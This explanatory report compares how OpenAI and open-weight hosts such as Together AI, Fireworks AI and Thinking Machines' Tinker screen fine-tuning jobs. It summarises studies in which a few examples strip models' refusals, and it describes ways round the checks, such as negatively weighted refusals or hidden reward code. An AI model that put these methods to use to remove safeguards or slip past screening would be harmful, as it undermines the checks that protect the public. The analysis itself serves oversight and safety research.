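# Fine-tuning safeguards at open-weight hosting platforms and closed-model vendors

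## Hosted fine-tuning and who controls the weights

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A law firm might tune a general chatbot on its own contracts so that drafts come out in the house style. Many organisations that want this lack suitable hardware, so they pay a company to run the training. Some of these companies are closed-model vendors, such as OpenAI, which keep their models' weights private and sell access to them. Others are hosts, such as Together AI, which tune or serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning at either kind of company can produce a model that answers harmful requests the original would have declined. Both can check for this, but how effective those checks are depends a good deal on who holds the weights afterwards.

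### What a tuning job does

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which token (a word or part of a word) it produces next. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A fine-tuning job starts from a trained model, called the base model whether or not it has already learned to refuse, and produces the tuned model.

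The customer supplies examples. A typical one has a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message, and the answer the customer would like to see. The dataset can be tiny: under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide for its customers as of August 2026, the minimum is ten examples and the suggested start is 50. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim of such a job as

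$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

θ is the base model's weights, and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. For each of the *m* examples, *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *a* the desired answer. −log *p* is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches one. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. Each adjustment is called a gradient step, and each pass through the dataset is called an epoch. Many services leave the base model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it.

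This formula does not depend on what the examples are about, so the same procedure raises the probability of contract clauses or working malware, whichever the examples contain. The formula also has no term for preserving what the base model learned earlier, including its refusals.

### Why tuning weakens refusals

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked, typically with a phrase like "I cannot fulfill your request". Developers train models to refuse requests in prohibited categories such as malware or fraud. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that this training adjusted.

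Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of a model's safety training survives fine-tuning. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst score. They then fine-tuned two models for five epochs each on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they could reach only through OpenAI's tuning service. Ten examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took only five gradient steps, and to 80.3% with fifty.

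The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorised ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), concludes that tuning had broadly removed the guardrails over harmful behaviour the models were already capable of, rather than teaching them new harmful behaviour. If that is right, the base model's abilities roughly limit the damage that tuning can do.

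Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data isn't openly harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model took on the persona of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent requests. After ten epochs on these, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 87.3%. Customers with no bad intent could also lose some of the safeguards. One epoch on Alpaca, a popular public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. (The starting rates differ between experiments because the system prompts did.) As far as the researchers could tell, their attacks never triggered OpenAI's screening of training data. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and the company may have changed its checks since.

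*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) partly explains why so few examples can undo so much training. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the version of Llama-2 without safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model that has begun to apologise seems mostly to carry on apologising, so safety training can reduce harmful answers while changing little beyond the first few tokens.

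A shallow change is easy to reverse. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful prompt-and-answer pairs, the probabilities of the earliest tokens shifted most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers consider this shallowness a likely but partial cause of the damage, and their evidence comes from the Llama-2 and Gemma models of that period.

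The models in the 2023 study are now obsolete, but researchers have since found the same weakness in newer ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning. The researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which excluded models too broken to be useful. At least one attack pushed each of the 21 models, including five variants with built-in defences, above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. These are worst cases, found with full access to the models and many attempts, so they are little guide to how harmful a single careless fine-tuning job would make a model. All 21 models were also small, with 8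 billion parameters or fewer in the main experiments.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also reports that careless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is benign, and that a small amount of harmful data weakens them further. The choice of benign data matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that tuning on them degraded safety.

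### Three arrangements

When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, it does so in much the same way wherever the training happens, but the location affects who can inspect the job and who can act on the result.

In the first arrangement, a vendor tunes its own closed model. The customer uploads a file of examples, names a base model and starts the job. The vendor runs the training in its private environment with its own code; in the 2023 experiments, the researchers could change only the number of epochs. When training ends, the customer receives an identifier for the tuned model and sends requests to it through the vendor's API, the interface other software uses to call the model. After each epoch, OpenAI also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. The customer can query the last three checkpoints on OpenAI's service but does not receive the weights.

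This lets the vendor end access at any time, and OpenAI is now doing so for commercial reasons. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as of August 2026, the company closed its self-serve tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, and for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 that date is 23 October 2026. A customer who had tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer anything could not run that model after the shutdown. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

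In the second arrangement, a host tunes an open-weight model. The host usually had no part in making the base model, and how much of the training it controls varies. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, as of May 2026, the customer writes the training loop and even the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and runs this script on an ordinary computer. The script calls Tinker, and Thinking Machines' computers calculate the gradients, update the weights and generate sample answers. The customer can then download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. As of July 2026, Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* describes similar options. Customers can run the tuned model on a dedicated endpoint at Together AI or download it as a standalone checkpoint.

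Customers have ordinary reasons to want the weights file. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) points out that a researcher who tunes Qwen, an open-weight model, at Together AI can share the resulting adapter so that others can reproduce the work. The researcher could not do this with a model tuned at OpenAI. But downloading the adapter also takes the tuned model out of the host's control.

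The third arrangement is self-hosting, in which users tune or run the model on hardware they own or rent, without a tuning service. Any open-weight model allows it. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and also offered it for tuning on Tinker, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Thinking Machines both develops and hosts Inkling, but a customer it turned away from Tinker could still download the weights and train them on other machines.

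| Control point | Vendor tunes its own closed model | Host tunes an open-weight model | User self-hosts an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model training | Vendor | The model's developer, usually a different company from the host | The model's developer |
| Customer data | Customer prepares it; vendor receives it and can screen it | Customer prepares it; host processes it and may be able to screen it | User alone |
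| Training code | Vendor; customer chooses a few settings | Host, or shared: at Tinker the customer writes the loop and loss function | User |
| Tuned weights | Vendor; customer gets a model identifier | Host holds a copy; customer can download one at Tinker and Together AI | User |
| Serving | Vendor only | Host, or any suitable machine once the customer has downloaded the weights | User |
| Revocation | Vendor can switch the tuned model off for everyone | Host can stop serving its own copy but cannot recall a downloaded one | No company can switch the user's copy off |

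Hossain and colleagues observe that defences applied during or after fine-tuning assume central control of the tuning process. They treat open-weight models as beyond such control, because people redistribute and adapt them without oversight. This is true of the developer that published the weights, but a hosting platform controls the jobs on its own machines. It could decline a dataset or test a tuned model before releasing it, much as a closed-model vendor could. Its control ends when the customer leaves, which the customer can do by taking the public base model elsewhere before the job or the tuned weights afterward.

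A closed-model vendor controls the only legitimate access to its model's weights, so a customer it rejects cannot tune that model elsewhere. Stanford HAI argues that a tuning service still brings a closed model closer to an open one in risk. When an open-weight host rejects a customer, the refusal may not prevent misuse, because the customer can go to another host or rent a machine.

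## What closed-model vendors check before a tuned model can be used

A closed-model vendor can stop a harmful tuning job by rejecting the customer's examples before training or by withholding the finished model. OpenAI does both. Its current customer guide covers only the check on the finished model, so most of what outsiders know about the check on the examples comes from a 2023 announcement and complaints on OpenAI's developer forum.

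### Upload, screening and training

A job begins when the customer uploads the examples and chooses a base model. According to OpenAI's guide, this can be a model the customer tuned earlier. Training may take minutes or hours.

OpenAI screens the training file for harmful content. When it first offered tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it used two systems to look for unsafe examples, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. One was the Moderation API, a free public tool that scores text for hate and other kinds of harm. The other was a moderation system that ran on GPT-4.

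The current guide leaves this step out, but developers who tune newer models have posted the error message they get when OpenAI rejects a file. In the version quoted in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, either the file has "too many examples" that breach OpenAI's usage policies, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that would breach them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples. The second reason concerns what the file would teach the model, so it might apply to a file in which no single example looks harmful. The message doesn't identify which reason applied or which lines caused the rejection.

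An earlier version of the message was more specific. In *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, a developer learned from it that too many examples were in the category "hate" and that the Moderation API would identify them. These details help honest customers repair a file, but they would also help someone trying to get a harmful one past the check, which may be why OpenAI dropped them.

OpenAI seems to screen files more strictly for some base models than for others. The developer who started *Fine-tuning blocked* had tuned GPT-3.5 on a dataset, then found that OpenAI rejected the same data for GPT-4.1 and every GPT-4o model. OpenAI also appears to screen the validation file, an optional second set of examples for measuring progress during training. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer reported that some jobs failed because of that file.

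In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a developer posted the log of a whole job from February 2026. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds and started the job three seconds later. Training took about 47 minutes. The log then records the creation of the tuned model and, in the same second, the start of an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies. The model therefore exists before OpenAI tests it, and the company controls only whether the customer can access it. The log has no separate entry for screening the files' content, which may be part of the initial validation.

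That job never produced a usable model. One test in the evaluation, "refusals_v3", stopped with an internal error, and after three tries the system marked the job as failed. Four other developers in the thread described the same problem, and some had already switched to completely different datasets. When OpenAI's test breaks down, the customer gets no model, just as if the model had failed the test. OpenAI can enforce this cautious default because the customer never holds the weights. Customers probably can't use saved checkpoints instead, since OpenAI tells them to wait until a job succeeds before retrieving any.

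### The evaluation after training

OpenAI documents this stage much more fully. Once a job is complete, the company assesses the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories:

- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
- hate, threatening hate, and threatening harassment
- violence
- encouragement of or instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- advice on committing illicit acts
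- propaganda, meaning praise of or help for ideologies that violate OpenAI's policies
- other advice that violates the policies
- sensitive data, and separately highly sensitive data

Some of these definitions are circular, so a customer learns little from them. OpenAI defines the "advice" category as advice or guidance that violates its policies, and it defines the two categories of sensitive data the same way. OpenAI's example of illicit advice is "how to shoplift". Instructions for making malware or weapons would presumably count as illicit advice too, since neither has its own category.

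Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. If *n* is the number of examples evaluated in category *c*, *f* the number that fail and *t* the highest failure rate OpenAI accepts, the model passes only if

$$\frac{f_c}{n_c} \le t_c \quad \text{for every category } c = 1, \dots, 13$$

OpenAI publishes neither the thresholds nor the number of examples. A single average across the 13 categories could hide a bad result in one of them, which matters if someone has tuned the model towards one kind of harm. Separate thresholds prevent this, but they also give a harmless model 13 chances to fail. If errors in the test gave such a model a 1% chance of failing each category, and those errors were independent, it would have about a 12% chance of failing at least one. The real error rates are unknown,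 and errors in similar categories probably occur together, which would lower the overall chance.

A customer whose model fails the checks gets a message naming the categories that missed their thresholds. The job's event log gives more detail under the label "moderation_checks". OpenAI suggests using this information to decide what to retrain. It also suggests looking for ideas for extra training examples in its Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, which in effect means training some of the lost refusals back in.

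OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, because a model that passes all 13 categories may still be unsuitable for a particular use. As of November 2026, OpenAI's tool for this, Evals, is read-only, and the company plans to close it on 30 November. It directs users to Promptfoo instead.

Testing the finished model can catch problems that screening the training file misses. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, even ordinary instruction data, which gives a screen little to flag, made models more willing to answer harmful requests. An evaluation can detect this change whatever caused it, provided that its test prompts bring out the harmful behaviour. Researchers have got harmful tuned models past a vendor's checks, including in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments that Stanford HAI summarises, but these experiments are too old to show how well OpenAI's current system works.

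### What the checks cost legitimate customers

Forum posts cannot show how often the checks go wrong. People tend to post when a job fails, and readers cannot inspect the data behind the complaint. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, so even a long list of complaints could represent a tiny share of jobs. The posts are still useful as accounts of what happens when a customer believes OpenAI has rejected a job by mistake.

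Several developers had checked their examples with the public Moderation API and still had the file rejected. The developer who quoted OpenAI's error message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had written a script to check every line. The developer first wrote that the API had flagged no examples, then that it had flagged "hardly anything". In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a long thread about GPT-4o mini, one developer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the API had flagged, and OpenAI rejected the rest. Another reported that the API had flagged nothing and that the highest score in any category was 0.12. One developer also reported that OpenAI had accepted some examples the API had flagged.

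If OpenAI still uses a second system alongside the Moderation API, as it did in 2023, a file could pass the public tool and still be rejected. But in the same thread, OpenAI's support team recommended that tool as a way to find problems before submitting a file. The error message no longer identifies the offending examples, so a customer who follows this advice and fails again can only guess what to remove.

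The customer who received that advice was an academic who wanted a model to classify political discourse, a task they had previously run on GPT-3.5. The examples included crude language and political argument. Support suggested removing or changing the problematic examples, but the researcher objected that dropping so much data would make the tuned model impossible to compare with the others in the study. A second attempt with SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of Twitter posts, produced the same error. The researcher then asked OpenAI to exempt the dataset and had received no reply almost three weeks later. Another developer in the thread had similar trouble with election campaign emails.

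The developer in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content* had a harder problem, because removing the hateful examples would have removed the whole dataset. The project was meant to produce counterspeech, which is a reply that tries to undermine a hateful message, so every example contained hate speech for the model to answer.

Projects like these pair a harmful message with a harmless answer, such as a label or a rebuttal. Training raises the probability of the answer, and the message is only context. A hateful message followed by a calm rebuttal therefore doesn't teach the model to write hate, although any tuning may weaken its refusals somewhat. A screen that scored the whole example could easily miss this distinction. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its screening to show whether that is what went wrong here.

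Other developers complained that results changed from one job to the next. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer described tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step analysis plans. The tuned model had once passed OpenAI's evaluation, but when the developer repeated the job with the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. The reply reads like an official response, but the thread doesn't show who wrote it. If it was official, OpenAI in effect accepted that it was at fault.

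*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes a similar problem with file screening. The developer who posted it reported that OpenAI was rejecting nearly all of their jobs, though it had accepted all of the data before. When the developer ran two jobs at the same time with identical examples, one finished and the other failed. The jobs differed only in whether the standing instructions were labeled "system" or "developer". A company could therefore spend weeks preparing a dataset without knowing whether OpenAI would accept it, or accept it again a month later.

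A job that fails late can also appear to have cost the developer money. In May 2026, thomas11 reported in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment. The developer insisted that the training data, written for a specialised programming language, contained no negative words. OpenAI's automated support later said that OpenAI had not charged for the failed job. By then the developer had spent a week trying to tune again, and the new job was stuck at file validation.

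### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve tuning

OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. The dates below come from the August 2026 and November versions of its deprecations page.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
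| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers lose the ability to start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

OpenAI added the last of these dates on 14 October 2026. Under the August timetable, customers could have expected to keep using their tuned GPT-4.1 models for some time after tuning ended. Now a model trained in the first days of January 2027 will work for little more than a week. Every base model in OpenAI's supervised tuning guide belongs to the GPT-4.1 family, so after 14 January customers will have no tuned version of any of them on the standard API. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity for models past their shutdown date, but doesn't say whether this includes tuned ones.

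The October notice gave customers three months, OpenAI's minimum for specialised variants of a model, instead of the usual six. The company gives no reason for the shorter period.

OpenAI ended self-serve fine-tuning because, it said, fewer customers needed it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. Writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than tuning, so OpenAI was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, in a report on business use of AI, OpenAI had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit and an ordinary GPT model to one bought off the rack.

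Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI coding agents without retraining them and so has some interest in the argument that tuning is fading. The quotation fits with what developers wrote after receiving the notice. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one questioned what would follow if models from GPT-5.5 onward were good at following instructions. Another guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and the developer who started *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether it wanted to save money. Neither offered evidence. The quoted parts of the email don't mention misuse or safety.

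Whatever OpenAI's motive, the withdrawal limits what a harmful tuned model could do. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models to the tuning platform while it winds down. Customers who can still tune are therefore working with models from April 2025, well behind the GPT-6 models OpenAI now sells. If a base model's abilities roughly cap the damage that tuning can do, as the Stanford researchers' findings suggest, that cap has not risen as OpenAI's other models have improved.

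OpenAI has announced no change to its tuning checks since August. Its *Changelog* of updates to developer services has no entry on fine-tuning between 28 May and 5 November 2026. The lack of an entry is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the changelog also omits the October notice that OpenAI will retire the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI has also changed its checks before without telling customers, if the developers' reports are accurate.

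Despite OpenAI's exit, business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Google Cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock as of May 2026, according to Sawers.

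## What specialist platforms for open-weight models do

OpenAI checks both the customer's training examples and the finished model in a fine-tuning job. Specialist platforms, whose main business is training or serving open-weight models, could run the same checks on their own machines. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Thinking Machines all prohibit harmful uses of their services and can suspend customers, but their fine-tuning product pages don't describe any routine check for violations.

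The companies may check without saying so. OpenAI, for example, screens training files but doesn't mention it in its current guide. A missing description is therefore only weak evidence that a company doesn't check, but without a description, customers and outsiders can't judge the safeguard.

### From training file to tuned model

A basic fine-tuning job at Together AI starts with an uploaded file, as at OpenAI. Together AI's product page, *Train & improve high-quality, fast models*, shows a command that specifies a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the training file, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to train an adapter. Customers can also upload pairs of answers, one marked preferred and one rejected, to train the model to favour the preferred kind. The page mentions no screening of the file and no safety test before the customer runs or downloads the model.

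On *Together Post-Training*, the page for a service in which customers write their own training code, Together AI promises "safeguards" that "stop a bad step instead of training on it". The passage is about technical faults that would lower the model's quality, not harmful content. The company also sells an evaluation tool, which it advertises as a way to measure quality.

Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* compares the privacy of three ways that customers can provide training data. In a managed job, the customer uploads a file, and Fireworks AI stores it until the customer deletes it. Customers can instead keep the file in their own cloud storage, and Fireworks AI reads it from there during training. With the Training API, the customer's own computer converts the examples into tokens and sends them in batches. Fireworks AI uses each batch for a training step without storing it as a dataset.

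The training content reaches Fireworks AI's machines in all three cases, so the company could examine it, but the guide describes no screening for misuse. According to the guide, the company keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days unless the customer asks for earlier deletion, while customers can delete an uploaded dataset as soon as the job finishes. If someone complained about a harmful model a week later, Fireworks AI might still have the model to test but no longer have the examples used to train it.

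According to Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*, the company does not store prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in or uses one of a few services that need storage. It does log metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request. This raises a similar problem for checking the finished model's answers, because Fireworks AI cannot go back through a customer's ordinary traffic to look for signs of misuse. The policy would still allow a filter that read each answer in memory before sending it, though the page doesn't describe one. Together AI lets customers switch off storage in their account's privacy settings.

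### What the terms allow a host to do

Together AI's terms of service, updated on 19 May 2026, prohibit customers from using the service to communicate material that is obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages criminal conduct. These bans fit a chatbot's answers better than a training job. The terms also include a general ban on breaking the law, but nothing about removing a model's refusals.

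Together AI may monitor customers' use to check that they comply with its terms. It can suspend a customer for breaching the terms, to meet a legal requirement, or to prevent "a credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or anyone else. This last power is probably the most useful against a dangerous tuned model, because Together AI could act without first showing that the customer broke a particular rule.

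Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (10 January 2026), which govern Tinker, deal with tuning more directly. Customers promise not to use the service to develop a model that violates the law or other people's rights. Thinking Machines has "the right (but not the obligation)" to review their use and content, automatically or by hand. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy, creating a security risk or exposing the company to liability, or for possible fraud. It can also limit or end access at any time without notice.

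Customers removed for breaking the rules can also lose the work they have stored on Tinker. After an ordinary termination, Thinking Machines tries to keep the customer's data and any downloadable weights available for 30 days, but it does not promise this to customers it removes for a breach.

In the same terms, Thinking Machines promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technologies. It could inspect a suspicious dataset, but apparently could not use it to train a better misuse detector.

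Fireworks AI's public wording is available second-hand from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Its record, *Acceptable Use Policy*, quotes a clause as it stood on 30 April 2026. The clause prohibits uses that promote hatred, violence or harm, along with anything Fireworks AI considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". Thinking Machines' terms contain almost exactly the same clause, with the same numbering. It looks like standard text for online services, and Thinking Machines' policy lists it alongside bans on spam, chain letters and web scraping. The clause is broad enough to cover a model tuned to write malware, but it gives little sign that either company has thought about how to find such a model.

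Fireworks AI revised its terms in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*, the company can now suspend or terminate accounts without notice or cause. ConductAtlas says its summary was machine-written and that no person has read it, so the actual clause may be narrower.

| Platform | Screening of training data | Safety test of the tuned model | Default filter on answers | Grounds for suspension |
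|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | None found | None found | None found | Breach of terms, credible risk of harm or liability, legal requirement |
| Fireworks AI | None found | None found | None found | Reportedly any reason or none |
| Tinker | None found | None found | None found | Breach of policy, security risk, liability, possible fraud; access can also end at any time without notice |

The "none found" entries are based on the companies' product pages and, for Together AI and Tinker, their terms. More detailed technical guides could describe checks that these documents leave out.

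The specialist platforms rely on prohibitions in their terms rather than a technical check, so the customer gets the tuned model unless someone notices a problem and decides to act. OpenAI, by contrast, withholds a tuned model unless it passes the evaluation.

According to Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence*, customers must consult the company's staff to get dedicated hardware, which they need for very large models or for changing all of a model's weights. The consultation is meant to help customers plan the work, but it also gives staff a chance to ask what the model is for. Anyone who only wants to train an adapter on shared hardware can start within minutes, and a small harmful job could easily be done this way.

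### How a Tinker job runs

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025 as a private beta. Developers had to request access, which let the company choose its first customers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* named Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research among the early users, whose projects ranged from proving theorems to reasoning about chemistry. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, Tinker at first supported models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and training ran on Thinking Machines' own clusters.

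InfoQ compared Tinker with Trainer, a software library from Hugging Face. When customers run Trainer on their own computers, no host can check the fine-tuning job. Tinker gives customers much of the same freedom, but runs the job on a host's hardware.

A simple supervised job, in which the model learns from example answers, goes as follows:

1. The customer's script converts the training examples into token IDs, the numbers assigned to each token.
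2. The script sends a batch of these numbers to Tinker with a command called "forward_backward". As Thinking Machines' *API Reference* shows, the request also names the loss function and can include settings for it.
3. Thinking Machines' computers run the model on the batch and calculate the gradients, which show how each trainable weight should change to reduce the loss.
4. A second command, "optim_step", uses the gradients to update the adapter. Tinker trains only adapters.
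5. The script can now send another batch, ask the partly trained model for answers with "sample", or save a checkpoint. The customer decides when to stop.

Thinking Machines describes its own role as carrying out "the exact computation you specified". This includes training aims quite different from copying the answers in a file. A general way to write many of them is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log p\,(x_t \mid x_{<t};\ \theta)$$

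L is the loss, and θ is again the model's weights. x_t is one token in the training text, x_{<t} is everything before it, and w_t is a number that controls how the token affects training. Training makes the token more likely when w_t is positive and less likely when it is negative. Ordinary supervised tuning usually sets w_t to one for tokens in the answer and zero for tokens in the user's prompt.

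The sign of w_t matters for safety because a host cannot tell from the text alone what the model is learning. Suppose a customer sent Tinker a thousand polite refusals with negative values of w_t. These would teach the model to refuse less, but a screen that looked only for harmful text would pass them all. A careful host could catch this by checking the values of w_t along with the text. A customer of Together AI's simpler service could try something similar by marking refusals as the rejected answers, but those labels are in the uploaded file, so Together AI could read them before training began.

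Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, hides more of the customer's purpose from the host. Together Post-Training also works this way. The customer's script asks Together AI to generate an answer, scores it with the customer's code, and sends back a training signal. The host sees the answer and the signal but doesn't need to see the scoring code, so it might have to infer from many scored answers that a customer was rewarding the model for, say, writing more convincing phishing emails.

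### Why there are fewer fixed points for a check

A service that accepts only a data file has the whole dataset before training starts, so it can check every example and reject the file if too many are harmful. Tinker receives batches as the job runs, and a customer can choose later batches based on the model's earlier answers, so the full dataset may not exist until the job ends. Thinking Machines could screen each batch, but it would have no final total for judging whether a few harmful examples were too many.

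The end of the job is just as hard to define. OpenAI's system handles training as one uninterrupted task, so OpenAI can test a tuned model before giving the customer access. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* describes the program object at the centre of a Tinker job as a model "that you can train and sample from", so customers can use their model between training steps. Since a few gradient steps on harmful data can be enough to undo a model's refusals, a test at the end of the job could come long after a customer had begun to use a harmful model.

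Thinking Machines could instead test the model whenever a customer saved or downloaded a checkpoint, so that the weights would at least be checked before they left its machines. But a customer running experiments may save many checkpoints, and each test would take time and computing power. The company would also need to decide how to handle models that customers use only on Tinker.

An open-weight model normally comes with a public tokenizer, the program that converts between text and token IDs, so a host that receives only tokens can still turn them back into readable text. Fireworks AI tells customers of its Training API that it never receives their raw training file, but acknowledges that the tokens "are your data".

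During training, Tinker also gives its host evidence that a service that only accepts training files lacks. Whenever a customer samples from the model, Thinking Machines' servers generate the answer. A series of detailed answers to requests for malware would be a better sign of trouble than most training files. To use such evidence, the company would have to monitor jobs continuously and stop some partway through. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which Thinking Machines argues for opening access to powerful models in stages, states that a tuning provider "can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access", but doesn't describe any particular monitoring or guardrail on Tinker.

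Several competitors have adopted a similar design. Together AI advertises Together Post-Training as "Tinker-compatible". Fireworks AI's Training API and Baseten's Loops also have customers run their own training loop and send batches with "forward_backward". The Loops reference guide lists commands for training a model, sampling from it, and saving and downloading checkpoints, but none for checking content. Any check that needs the complete dataset before training would therefore miss a growing part of the hosted market, even if every company adopted it for uploaded files.

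Before releasing its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tried to measure how much harm a customer could do by removing their refusals. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that these versions gave no new help with the tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. The company doesn't regard refusals as a durable safeguard for a model whose weights are public.

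If those results are right, testing each customer's version of Inkling is less urgent, because someone intent on misuse could get similar help from models that can already be downloaded. But Thinking Machines ran the fine-tuning study itself and tested only its own two models, not the Qwen and Llama models that customers can also tune on Tinker.

### How the base model's licence reaches the customer

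A developer that publishes a model's weights normally attaches a licence letting others use them under certain conditions. A host needs this permission to run the model, and a customer needs it to fine-tune the model and use the result.

When a customer uses another developer's model on Thinking Machines, their right to use it comes from an agreement with that developer. Thinking Machines is not a party to the agreement and makes the customer responsible for their side of it. Together AI also makes customers responsible for complying with a model's terms, and says those terms take priority if they conflict with Together AI's. A licence that sets no limits on use would probably not override Together AI's ban on criminal material, because a customer can comply with both.

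The host can still act when a customer breaks a developer's rules. Tinker's acceptable use policy prohibits customers from violating third-party terms, so Thinking Machines would have a reason to suspend the account of a customer who used a Llama model in breach of Meta's licence. Tinker's terms don't oblige the company to look for such breaches.

How much this matters depends on what the licence prohibits. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, applies to the company's own models, including modified versions. It is far more specific than the general policy for Tinker, naming biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, malicious code, attacks on power grids and water systems, and sexual material involving minors. Anyone who lets other people use the model through a product is also responsible for those users' compliance. For Inkling on Tinker,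 the model policy overrides the general terms where they conflict.

The policy does not apply to a Qwen model on the same platform. A customer using Qwen must follow Tinker's general terms and the licence Alibaba chose. Two customers could therefore send Thinking Machines identical data but face different rules because they chose different base models.

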